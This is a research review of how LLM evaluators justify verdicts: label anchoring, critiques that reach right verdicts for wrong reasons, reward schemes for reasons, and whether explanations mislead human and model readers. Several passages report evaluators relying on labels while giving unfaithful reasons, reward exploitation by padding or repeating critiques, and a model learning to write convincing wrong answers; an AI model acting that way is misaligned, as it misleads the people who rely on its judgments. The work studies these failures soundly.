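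The main index divides the verdicts' movement towards the label by their total movement, so even a tiny shift can score 1.00. With the evidence lock, Qwen2.5-7B moved 1.0 point towards the favoured label and 0.3 points towards the other summary, for a score of 1.0/1.3, or 0.77. With the ordinary prompt, it moved 29 points towards the label and scored 1.00. The index therefore rates a trivial shift almost as badly as a large one, and here it understates how much the evidence lock helped.

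The results on false labels are inconsistent. The main text reports that verdicts barely moved towards the false labels with the ordinary prompt, while the appendix describes strong anchoring in the same condition. According to the appendix, Mistral-7B chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs with false labels and all 1,000 with "true" ones. Yet 76 percent of its verdicts changed after the correction. If the pairs were the same, the changed verdicts contradict those it gave when it saw the "true" labels from the start.

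One possible explanation is that a correction prompts a model to change its mind in whichever direction is available. The study lacks the control used in Hu and Qu's conformity experiment, in which the model simply answers again. Without that control, the 76 to 85 percent figure is not a valid measure of how strongly labels anchor verdicts.

The criterion-based prompt is also a poor test of reasoning by criteria, because its printed template asks for the verdict before the explanation. The model therefore can't work through the criteria in its reply before giving a verdict. The results do show that naming criteria did not make the verdict harder to sway, and may have made it easier.

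The evidence lock changes several things at once. The model must write before deciding, provide quotations, and score separately from taking notes, and the total is calculated by arithmetic. The arithmetic alone could produce many ties, because two paraphrases will often get the same whole-number scores, and Wang and colleagues found that writing an explanation pushes scores together. With labels hidden, 82 to 94 percent of pairs tied under the evidence lock, so there were few preferences for a label to change. Ties were correct for these pairs, but the study does not report how well the evidence lock picks the better summary when one is clearly better.

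*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) offers some independent support for the design. It found that a model's final answer depended more on its written reasoning when the model split a question into parts and answered them separately than when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. A direct test of the evidence lock would be to alter one of the locked notes and check whether the score changes to match. Tapwal and colleagues did not try this.

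Their figures on how much the explanations changed are probably wrong. They measured the distance between two explanations as

δ = (1 − cos)/2

where cos is the cosine similarity of the numerical vectors that represent the texts, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. When labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same, δ was 0.75 to 0.81, which implies a cosine between −0.50 and −0.62. Explanations of the same verdict on the same two summaries should be fairly similar, and even unrelated texts seldom point in opposite directions. In the padding and tone tests, δ was 0.08 to 0.28, which is much more believable. An error in the calculation seems likelier than such drastic rewriting.

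### What a cue test leaves open

Tapwal and colleagues treat stability under changing cues as necessary, though not sufficient, for reliable explanations. But an explanation can be faithful without being stable. An evaluator that writes "I prefer A because an expert wrote it" fails their test, even though that may be its actual reason for preferring A. An auditor could at least see from the explanation that the evaluator was relying on who wrote A.

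An evaluator's stated reasons may be unfaithful even if it ignores the cue being tested. In the six models Marioriyad and colleagues tested, gender labels shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction. But labels describing a story's author as educated or uneducated shifted the verdicts of one of those models, Qwen3-235B, by 74 points. Researchers can't test every cue, and a test of gender alone would have missed this effect.

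Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, proposes a comparison for models that explain people's choices, which would also suit evaluators. A second system receives only the decision and writes plausible reasons for it. If its reasons do as well on a test as the original ones, the test cannot distinguish explanation from rationalization. Most cue tests of evaluators lack this comparison.

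Researchers can also examine a model's internal activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to predict human preferences from the activations of 64 open evaluators. On pairs of answers designed to mislead, the probe matched human preferences more often than the evaluators' own verdicts did. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used activations from before the verdict to predict whether four evaluators would change their choice when the answers swapped places. Both papers caution that the evaluator may not have used the information a probe can read. To test the legal realists' claim that the hunch comes first, a researcher would need to read the activations before the critique begins and then change them to see whether the verdict changes.

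Unfaithful reasons can also accompany accurate verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues had the five models compare language-model summaries with summaries from four older extraction programs, and the models chose the language model's summary in 19,965 of 20,000 comparisons. The researchers attributed this to real differences in quality. An evaluator that looked only at the labels could have reached nearly all the same verdicts while praising each winner for its coverage. It would have seemed accurate until an older program produced the better summary or someone swapped the labels.

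## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, and the effect of training

Most developers reward only the verdict in training, which doesn't stop an evaluator from relying on labels or other shortcuts. An evaluator with only two answers to choose from can often be right for a bad reason.

Suppose that a share p of a model's critiques are sound and always lead to the right verdict, and that an unsound critique leads to it with probability g. The share of right verdicts that come with unsound critiques is then

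(1 − p)g / [p + (1 − p)g]

If half the critiques are sound and the rest are no better than a coin toss between two answers (g = 0.5), a third of the correct verdicts have unsound critiques. If the model instead has to produce the answer to a maths problem, and unsound working reaches the correct answer one time in a hundred, that share falls to 1 percent. Training that rewards correct verdicts makes everything in a rewarded reply more likely, so in the first case a third of the critiques it reinforces are unsound.

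For this reason, developers who train models on maths often drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open-ended ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* points out that a comparison of two answers can't be rewritten that way.

### How often right verdicts have flawed critiques

The Qwen-Character team at Alibaba, which wrote that paper in January 2026, tested several models on both kinds of task. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems with open answers, the models very rarely reached a correct answer through invalid working. On HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs with experts' preferences and written comments, 26.1 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct preferences came with a flawed critique. The figure was 33.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2 percent for a 7B version of RM-R1.

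"Flawed" here means that the critique's main arguments had too little in common with the human expert's. The team chose this measure after labelling 49 critiques by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels 49 percent of the time when asked directly whether each critique was correct, and 86 percent of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with the expert's. These figures are rough, since each critique accounts for about two percentage points.

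The measure catches some plain errors. In one of the paper's examples, a model compares two accounts of the French Revolution, calls both factually correct, and prefers the first for its structure. The human expert preferred the first because the second contained historical errors. But the measure would also count a critique as flawed for giving a good reason that the expert had not thought of.

The share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons depends heavily on how the reasons are judged. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also used HelpSteer3, but had Gemini 3 Pro merge several experts' comments into one reference explanation. A critique passed if it named the deciding factor. By this test, 12.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had wrong reasons, less than half the Qwen-Character figure for the same model.

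Reasoning before the reply usually lowered the rate in Lai and colleagues' tests. The rate fell from 20.5 to 11.7 percent for GPT-5 and from 44.8 to 34.9 percent for a 4B Qwen3 model, but rose from 24.9 to 29.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

### Counting the experts' reasons

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026), Wang and colleagues measured evaluators' reasons in more detail. They took 250 HelpSteer3 examples from each of four areas and had GPT-5 split every expert's comments into separate reasons, dropping generic remarks. They kept only the examples with three to seven reasons. Each evaluator then listed its own reasons, most important first, before giving its verdict. Another model scored how well each pair of evaluator and expert reasons matched, from 0 to 1.

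Each human reason can match only one of the evaluator's, and the other way round. Without this rule, a single broad statement such as "B follows the instructions better" could match several specific complaints at once. If example k has nₖ human reasons, and Sₖ is the highest total score that any one-to-one matching achieves, then

rationale consistency = (1/N) Σ Sₖ / nₖ

where N is the number of examples.

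In the advertising example, three of o3's reasons match the expert's points about the missing product name, the length limit and the dropped idea of playing in advance, but none matches the point about hashtags, so o3 scores 3/4. o3-mini reaches the same verdict but scores 0/4. Its praise for B's heading touches on the length limit but gets no credit because the expert's point was that A's slogans are too long.

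The point about the dropped idea counts against B, the answer the expert preferred. Rationale consistency therefore measures the share of the expert's points that the evaluator also noticed, not how well the evaluator's reasons support its verdict. It also doesn't account for false reasons, so an evaluator that listed o3's three matching points and two invented ones would still score 3/4.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored about 0.4. This is better than it sounds because the evaluators could list only a fixed number of reasons. With a limit of five, a perfect list would score 5/7, or 0.71, on an example with seven. The score is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would give. Comparisons between models are more informative. Although o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, o3-mini's consistency was almost 50 percent lower.

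The scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching (R² = 0.983). On 207 creative-writing examples with reasons from other annotators, the models ranked in much the same order (rank correlation 0.85). These checks show that the measurement is repeatable, but not that the experts' reasons are right.

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually means that a model behaves well in training in order to keep different goals of its own, which is a much stronger claim. Nothing in these experiments suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

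### Training on verdicts alone

Wang and colleagues next trained Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning. When the reward depended only on the verdict, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8 to 62.0 percent. Before training, most reasons cited something specific, such as where an error occurs. Afterwards, more were remarks like "the code has a logical error" that gave no location.

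The researchers' explanation is that checking evidence takes effort and adds little reward, because the model can often earn the reward without checking. Training never penalised vague critiques, so the model shifted towards easier cues that gave the same verdicts.

Two other teams found a similar decline. Lai and colleagues compared training on verdicts alone with training that also required the right reasons. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen and colleagues had their model list criteria, decide which answer was better on each, and then give an overall verdict. The table shows the results for the reasons, in percent.

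| Study | Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarding verdicts | Rewarding verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Human reasons recovered | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, creative writing | Human reasons recovered | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Lai and colleagues, 14B | Right verdicts with wrong reasons | 40.0 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B | Right verdicts with wrong reasons | 45.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
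| Chen and colleagues | Right decisions on single criteria | 58.6 | 54.3 | 65.8 |

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on final verdicts rose from 72.8 to 74.9 percent while decisions on individual criteria got worse. We would expect this if the model had started to pick a winner first and then award it most of the criteria. It is also harder to object that the evaluator merely had different reasons from the expert, because the comparison includes only criteria that both used.

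Verdict-only training did not always make the reasons worse. Lai and colleagues' 8B model gave wrong reasons slightly less often on HelpSteer3 afterwards, and only slightly more often on two other benchmarks. All three teams trained Qwen3 models and took most of these measurements on HelpSteer3, so other models might behave differently.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

Wang and colleagues' remedy was to multiply two rewards. The first is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is average precision, a measure from research on search engines:

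R = Σ P(k) · m(k) / n

Here m(k) is 1 if the k-th reason in the evaluator's list matches a human reason and 0 if it doesn't, P(k) is the share of the first k reasons that match, and n is the number of human reasons. Suppose an expert gave four reasons and the evaluator lists five, three of which match. If the matches come first, R is (1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.75. If they come last, R is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or about 0.36. A critique like o3-mini's scores 0, even with the right verdict.

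With this reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05 percent of reasons, and 98.7 percent of reasons cited specific evidence. Part of this was bound to happen because GPT-5 had already removed the generic remarks from the experts' lists, so a model that learned to match those lists would learn to be specific. A reason that cites a line of code can also still be wrong about it.

Accuracy was also higher with the multiplied reward than with verdict-only training. On JudgeBench, the 30B model scored 82.0 percent instead of 75.7, and the 14B model scored 79.1 instead of 70.0. The gains on RM-Bench were 2.2 and 3.1 points, respectively. Most of the 30B model's improvement on JudgeBench came from coding (76.2 to 95.2 percent) and knowledge (65.6 to 73.4), while its maths score did not change.

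Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, because the reward did not require the two to agree. When the Qwen-Character team gave extra credit for good critiques even if the verdict was wrong, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 0.6 points lower than when only correct verdicts could earn that credit.

A reward for reasons also gives the model something new to exploit. When the Qwen-Character team rewarded the share of human points that a critique covered, the model wrote far too many points. After the team switched to F1, which also penalises points that match no human point, the model began repeating the same critique in long training runs. One-to-one matching offers some protection, because a repeated point can't match the same human point twice.

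Most preference data has no human comments, and the Qwen-Character team found that it could not simply ignore this. Rewarding reasons on the examples with comments and verdicts on the rest did worse than rewarding verdicts throughout. The team therefore trained a second model to predict how closely a critique would match a human one, and kept updating it as the evaluator's critiques changed. With this method a 7B evaluator averaged 63.4 percent on the seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6 percent without the reward for reasons. (The paper prints 64.8 percent for the first figure, but the seven scores average 63.4.)

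### EnGRICH and a less flattering comparison

Li and colleagues published *EnGRICH* in October 2026. It uses human comments on 12,000 answer pairs to help train an evaluator on 60,000. One helper model learns from the comments to write one to five key points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another checks the evaluator's critique and marks each key point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of each, the critique's score is

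q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three of four points and misses one scores 6/7, or 0.86. If it gets the fourth point wrong instead, it scores 6/8, or 0.75, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. Right verdicts earn 1 plus a multiple of q, and wrong ones earn 0.

The key points are also used when every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong and the evaluator would otherwise learn nothing from the pair. The evaluator gets one of its critiques back with the marks, but without the right verdict, and tries again. Training uses the new attempt if its verdict is right.

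Li and colleagues also re-ran the two earlier methods on the same base models. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, in percent.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts alone | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' reward | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Qwen-Character team's reward | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Neither earlier method clearly beat verdict-only training here. Wang and colleagues' reward was at a disadvantage because it needs human reasons, so it could use only the 12,000 pairs with comments, while verdict-only training used all 60,000. Roughly matching verdict-only training with a fifth of the data is a respectable result. The Qwen-Character team's method did not have this disadvantage, because it used the full set. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, which may have widened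 EnGRICH's lead.

When Li and colleagues removed the reward for reasons from the Gemma model but kept the second attempts, average accuracy fell by 2.2 points, and the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques rose from 17.1 to 25.8 percent. The reward for reasons therefore seems to account for most of EnGRICH's lead over verdict-only training.

### Better reasons and better-trained models

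Lai and colleagues give an example of why an evaluator's reasons might matter when it trains another model. The evaluators Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had nearly equal accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.1 and 74.7 percent), but RRM-32B gave the wrong reasons for 59.0 percent of its correct verdicts, against 40.0 percent for Qwen3-14B. When each evaluator supplied rewards to train the same chatbot, rewards kept rising in both cases. The chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B improved, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on tests of maths, code and conversation.

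Lai and colleagues correlated evaluators' HelpSteer3 scores with the quality of the chatbots those evaluators had trained. The correlation was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for the share of verdicts with both the right answer and the right reasons. This contrast depends largely on RRM-32B. Among the other six evaluators, the correlations work out at 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter measure, and six evaluators are too few to establish that either measure is the better predictor.

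Direct comparisons of the two kinds of training are better evidence. With Lai and colleagues' 14B evaluators, the chatbot averaged 59.4 over eight benchmarks when the evaluator was trained on verdicts alone and 61.7 when it was also trained on reasons. Wang and colleagues' multiplied reward raised a chatbot's creative-writing score from 62.0 to 69.1 percent. Its score on other hard prompts rose from 19.1 to 21.2, but the margins of error for those two scores overlap.

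Language models graded much of this output, and they might share the evaluators' preferences. IFEval avoids this problem by using a program to check whether a reply follows its instructions, such as a word limit. Li and colleagues' chatbot scored 84.8 percent on IFEval before training, 83.7 percent after training with the verdict-only evaluator, and 87.1 percent after training with EnGRICH's evaluator.

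### Whether human reasons are the right standard

Except for one part of Chen and colleagues' method, all of these rewards depend on reference reasons, whose writers may have been rationalizing. The legal practitioners in Katz's experiments left out the sympathies that had influenced them, and the students in the jam study wrote down whatever was easy to put into words. HelpSteer3's experts could have done the same. If so, an evaluator trained on their comments would learn how experts justify their preferences, which may differ from how they form them.

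A reason can also be valid even if it differs from the expert's. Lai and colleagues illustrate wrong reasons with a user who froze during a presentation. The evaluator prefers a reply because its bulleted list is easy to scan, while the reason given in the reference is the reply's empathy. The evaluator has surely missed the main point, but its comment about the list is true. In *Judging the Justification*, Sun and colleagues describe the opposite case, a critique that resembles the reference but relies on unsupported claims.

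Lai and colleagues answer that this is more of a problem in theory than in practice, because the strongest models rarely miss the reference reasons. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references, decided which critiques matched them, and had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any model tested. For data without human comments, the references were rationalizations by design, because the researchers told Gemini which answer had won and instructed it to explain why, using minor differences such as tone or formatting if it found no important one.

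A better reply uses Wasserstrom's distinction between discovery (how someone reaches a decision) and justification (what supports it). A slogan of 119 characters breaks a limit of 100, whatever first made the expert dislike it. Training on that reason can teach an evaluator to count characters even if the expert noticed the length only afterwards. We still won't know what led the expert to the verdict, but an evaluator doesn't need to know that to judge the next advertisement correctly.

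The accuracy gains support this reply. RM-Bench and JudgeBench do not score reasons, and JudgeBench's labels come from questions with known solutions. If the experts' reasons had little substance, learning to reproduce them should not have helped a model find the correct program.

What the reward for reasons measures seems to matter, and a poor standard for reasons can be worse than none. The gains could also come from using any graded reward, because it separates better attempts from worse ones even when all the sampled verdicts on a question are right. Under verdict-only training, a model learns nothing from such a question. But one of Li and colleagues' tests counts against this explanation. When they stopped updating the model that writes the key points, the evaluator still received graded rewards, but its average accuracy was 66.7 percent, below the 67.4 percent from training on verdicts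 alone.

However, human reasons may not be necessary. Sun and colleagues score critiques on three measures without a reference explanation. Soundness measures whether the evidence supports each claim, and a conclusion can score no higher than its weakest premise. Coverage measures how many of the important differences the critique addresses, using a list from a model that has not seen the critique. Decision support measures whether the verified points are enough to justify the verdict. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three, so a critique that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.43, whereas the average would be 0.63.

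For each pair of answers, Sun and colleagues sampled eight judgments. When all eight had the right verdict, the researchers trained the evaluator to prefer the judgment with the best reasons to the one with the worst, if the two scores were far enough apart. An 8B Qwen3 model trained this way scored 76.2 percent on RM-Bench and 52.0 percent on JudgeBench, compared with 73.5 and 48.3 percent when trained on the same data with verdicts alone. Llama-3.1-8B gained about as much. These gains are evidence that rewarding good reasons helps, but not that an expert's reasons are the only good ones.

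Checking only that a critique supports its verdict would not be enough. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, looked at verdicts that disagreed with the human label. In 65.8 percent of these cases, another model could infer the judge's wrong verdict from its reasons. A coherent argument for a wrong answer would score well on decision support, and only the other two scores could reveal the error.

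*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a simpler test that also needs no human-written reasons. For each correct verdict, a model decides whether the critique identifies a specific and substantive advantage of the better answer. An unusual but valid reason passes, while praise for formatting fails. The result depends on the checking model, and the Qwen-Character team found that models were unreliable at judging critiques without a human critique for comparison.

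Better reasons do not necessarily reflect how a model reached its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the verdicts diverged from them, so a model can evidently learn the two separately. Encouragingly, Sun and colleagues' training made correct verdicts more likely to stay correct when the order of the answers changed, by up to 14.8 points, although that comparison is with the untrained models. None of these studies swapped labels or padded an answer to test whether the improved reasons would mention the change.

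## How written reasons affect the people and models who read them

Training can improve an evaluator's reasons, but the reasons help a reader only if they lead her to accept the right verdicts and reject the wrong ones. Researchers can measure this by showing the same verdicts to some readers with reasons and to others without. Let a be the share of right verdicts that readers accept, and b the share of wrong verdicts they accept. Then a − b is 0 for a reader who accepts everything and 1 for a reader who makes no mistakes.

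Suppose an evaluator chooses between two answers 100 times and is right 80 times. A reader then either accepts each verdict or picks the other answer. Without reasons, she accepts 70 percent of the right verdicts and 40 percent of the wrong ones, so she is correct 68 times, 56 by accepting right verdicts and 12 by rejecting wrong ones. With reasons, she accepts 90 percent of the right verdicts and 70 percent of the wrong ones, so she is correct 78 times, 72 by accepting right verdicts and 6 by rejecting wrong ones.

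| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Difference | Reader correct if 80 verdicts are right | Reader correct if 50 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 68 | 65 |
| With reasons | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 78 | 60 |

Her accuracy rose by ten points even though, by this measure, she became worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. She gained by deferring more often to an evaluator that is better at the task. She would have been correct 80 times if she had accepted every verdict unread.

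If the evaluator is right with probability p, the reader's accuracy is

p · a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Reasons therefore change the reader's accuracy by p times the rise in a, minus (1 − p) times the rise in b. Here the rises are 0.2 and 0.3, so the two terms cancel when p = 0.6. The evaluator in the last column of the table is right only half the time, less often than the reader. If she responds to its reasons in the same way, they lower her accuracy from 65 to 60 percent.

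### Experiments on over-reliance

Many early experiments seemed to show that explanations help people work with AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that in eight such studies the AI would have done better alone than with a person making the final decision. In one of them, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51.1 percent on their own and 74.6 percent with a model's help, while the model alone scored 87.0 percent.

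Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, which removed most of the benefit of deferring to it. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), with about 100 people in each condition. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words. For the LSAT, one of the researchers condensed the explanations in a preparation book to at most two sentences and wrote an equally polished argument for every wrong answer.

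Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people were 89 percent accurate when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 percent accurate when it also highlighted words supporting its choice. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious. The researchers also tried showing the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI had low confidence in its recommendation. People then agreed with those recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly.

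In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an evaluator that was weaker than its readers. They built a model that searches the web and labels sentences written by Gemini as accurate or inaccurate. It beat human raters over the whole test set, but on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for a majority vote of unaided people. The researchers then gave raters different parts of the model's output, with about 72 people in each of ten conditions.

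When raters saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict together, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 86 percent on sentences the model had labelled correctly. It fell significantly on sentences the model had labelled wrongly, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. The verdict alone caused no statistically significant harm, although the result was borderline. Showing raters two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts avoided over-reliance, but it also didn't help them when the model was right.

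Raters did best when they saw only the search results and quotations from web pages. Their agreement with the model's correct labels rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent, while their agreement with its wrong labels fell slightly, from about 38 to 36 percent, so the gap between the two grew by about ten points. Jain and colleagues note that the quotations may have been sound even when the model drew the wrong conclusion from them.

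Practice changed these results. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7 percent on the full test set, up from 75.1 percent in the first. The quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the model's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

### When written explanations helped people recover from errors

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a case where explanations helped people both accept an AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Eighty people each answered ten LSAT questions, six of which the AI had answered correctly. Because each question had several options, the researchers counted a wrong answer as corrected only when the person rejected it and found the right one.

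| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, where they had made little difference, and the newer model's explanations outperformed them. People who read the newer explanations also beat the AI's own 60 percent accuracy, which they could not have done just by deferring to it. But each row represents only 20 people, and they still corrected fewer than half of the AI's errors. The paper also reports an identical test statistic for recovery and for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, so the evidence on recovery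 is less certain than that on accuracy.

The same kind of help failed on visual puzzles that ask for the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0 percent alone, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 percent after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed after they saw the AI's answer but rose significantly after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The explanations were either written reasons or heatmaps of the image, and these averages combine the two.

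In a second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, with 20 people per condition, those who read explanations agreed with 84.2 percent of right answers but recovered from only 16.2 percent of wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5 percent, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055).

### Critiques for code reviewers

In these experiments, the reasons supported a recommendation. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques that only list problems. The OpenAI team trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to comment on ChatGPT's programs and attach each comment to a quoted piece of code.

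To know what a good review should find, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each program.

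But CriticGPT also invented bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. The researchers could adjust this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one by its quality score plus a bonus for each passage it quoted. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which missed fewer bugs but invented more of them.

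Other reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. On programs with bugs that earlier raters had found in normal work, these reviewers wrote much more complete critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented or trivial problems, but more than the critiques of people working alone. They often deleted comments, so they were not just approving what they read. McAleese and colleagues did not report what shares of the true and false comments remained after review, which would have measured acceptance directly.

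CriticGPT also critiqued answers, mostly unrelated to code, that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24 percent of these reviews, the person agreed that a problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who checked "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 percent.

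These two figures are hard to compare because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had claimed a problem. If it claimed a problem in a quarter of the answers, 24 percent of those would be 6 percent of all answers, the same rate as without critiques. There was also no trusted label to show whether the critiques revealed real faults or persuaded people of false ones. The evidence from code is stronger because the researchers knew where many of the bugs were.

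### Public acceptance of reasoned decisions

Courts and agencies also want people who would have decided differently to accept their decisions. To test whether reasons help, Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues described decisions about schools to members of the public (*When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, 2014). People accepted a closed-door procedure more readily if the decision-makers carefully justified the result afterwards. Opening the meeting to the public increased acceptance further only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate.

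Readers may judge a decision more by its outcome than by the reasons given for it. In *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*, Dan Simon and Nicholas Scurich (2011) gave 700 people court decisions with different kinds of reasoning. Although asked to set the outcome aside, participants rated decisions highly when they agreed with the result and poorly when they did not. The kind of reasoning affected the ratings only of those who disagreed with the result.

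Reasons can therefore make some decisions more acceptable, even when officials write the reasons after deciding. Neither experiment shows that people accept good decisions more readily than bad ones. Participants also had nothing at stake in the cases they judged, and someone who has just lost a lawsuit may be harder to persuade.

### Models as readers

Many critiques are read only by another model. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, explanations led LLM judges to accept more answers about images, both right and wrong. Without an explanation, the 14 models accepted on average 76.7 percent of right answers and 57.6 percent of wrong ones. With an ordinary explanation, those averages rose to 87.4 and 70.3 percent.

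To find out whether the models had become worse at telling answers apart or just readier to accept, the researchers used a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(a) − z(b)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, which accounts for rates close to 100 percent having little room to rise. Average d′ hardly changed, while the models' threshold for accepting an answer fell significantly. For the reader in the invented example, d′ is 0.78 without reasons and 0.76 with them, so most of her apparent loss of discernment also comes from being more willing to accept answers.

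Overall accuracy can hide this change. In the image test, a little over half of the answers were wrong, and accuracy fell from 58.3 to about 56.6 percent. If 80 percent of the answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would have raised accuracy from about 70 to 76 percent. A developer who tests on mostly correct answers could therefore mistake readers' greater willingness to accept answers for better judgment.

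The models rejected many more answers, including correct ones, when the explanation belonged to a different question. Across 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical an explanation was did not correlate with how many wrong answers the models accepted. Training can also produce misleading arguments without anyone asking for them. For example, Zhou's model learned through self-play to write more convincing wrong answers.

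*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that model-written arguments changed how plausible both people and models found common-sense inferences, and that models were more sensitive to the arguments than people were.

Agreement between several model readers is weak evidence that a set of reasons is good. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three LLM judges and three human annotators rated models' reasoning about European human rights cases. The LLM judges agreed with one another much more than the annotators did on how comprehensive the reasoning was (0.41 against 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Yet each LLM judge's scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33, and that average is itself an unreliable standard because the annotators hardly agreed. The quality of the reasoning was also almost unrelated to whether the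 model had predicted the court's decision correctly.

### True reasons that do not help

An explanation can be accurate and still mislead someone who acts on it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for US public housing who have assets above the $100,000 limit and also own a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualifies them. A model correctly gives the excess assets as the reason for refusal. The family brings its assets below the limit, applies again, and is refused again because of the home.

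An explanation shows the applicant how to succeed only if it cites at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. Here the reasons are {assets} and {home}, so citing only one of them doesn't show the applicant how to succeed. If two reasons share a fact, changing that fact can remove both.

Arunkumar V tested 20 models on rules for welfare benefits, student aid and computer access, where a program can compute exactly which changes would reverse a refusal. Three LLM judges each rated 2,800 of the models' explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5.

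These ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. In random pairs of one useful and one useless explanation, the useful one got the higher rating only 56 to 62 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50 percent, and ratings that tracked usefulness well would give close to 100. The ratings were hardly better at separating explanations that cited a true reason from those that didn't. Most of the explanations did cite one, though, so the high ratings were not necessarily wrong.

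Two of the LLM judges did much better when asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved. The figure rose to 97 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 92 percent for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 67 percent for Qwen3.8-27B. A developer who wants a model to check critiques should therefore ask it whether acting on them would fix the answer, after first testing whether the model can tell.

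Models that read these explanations had the same problem as the family. Six models read refusals that each had at least two independent reasons and chose which facts to change. When the explanation gave one true reason, their changes addressed every reason in only 1 to 4 percent of trials. When it gave all the reasons, they succeeded in 11 to 96 percent, depending on the model. A critique that names only one of a program's two fatal bugs could similarly mislead a model that revises the program.

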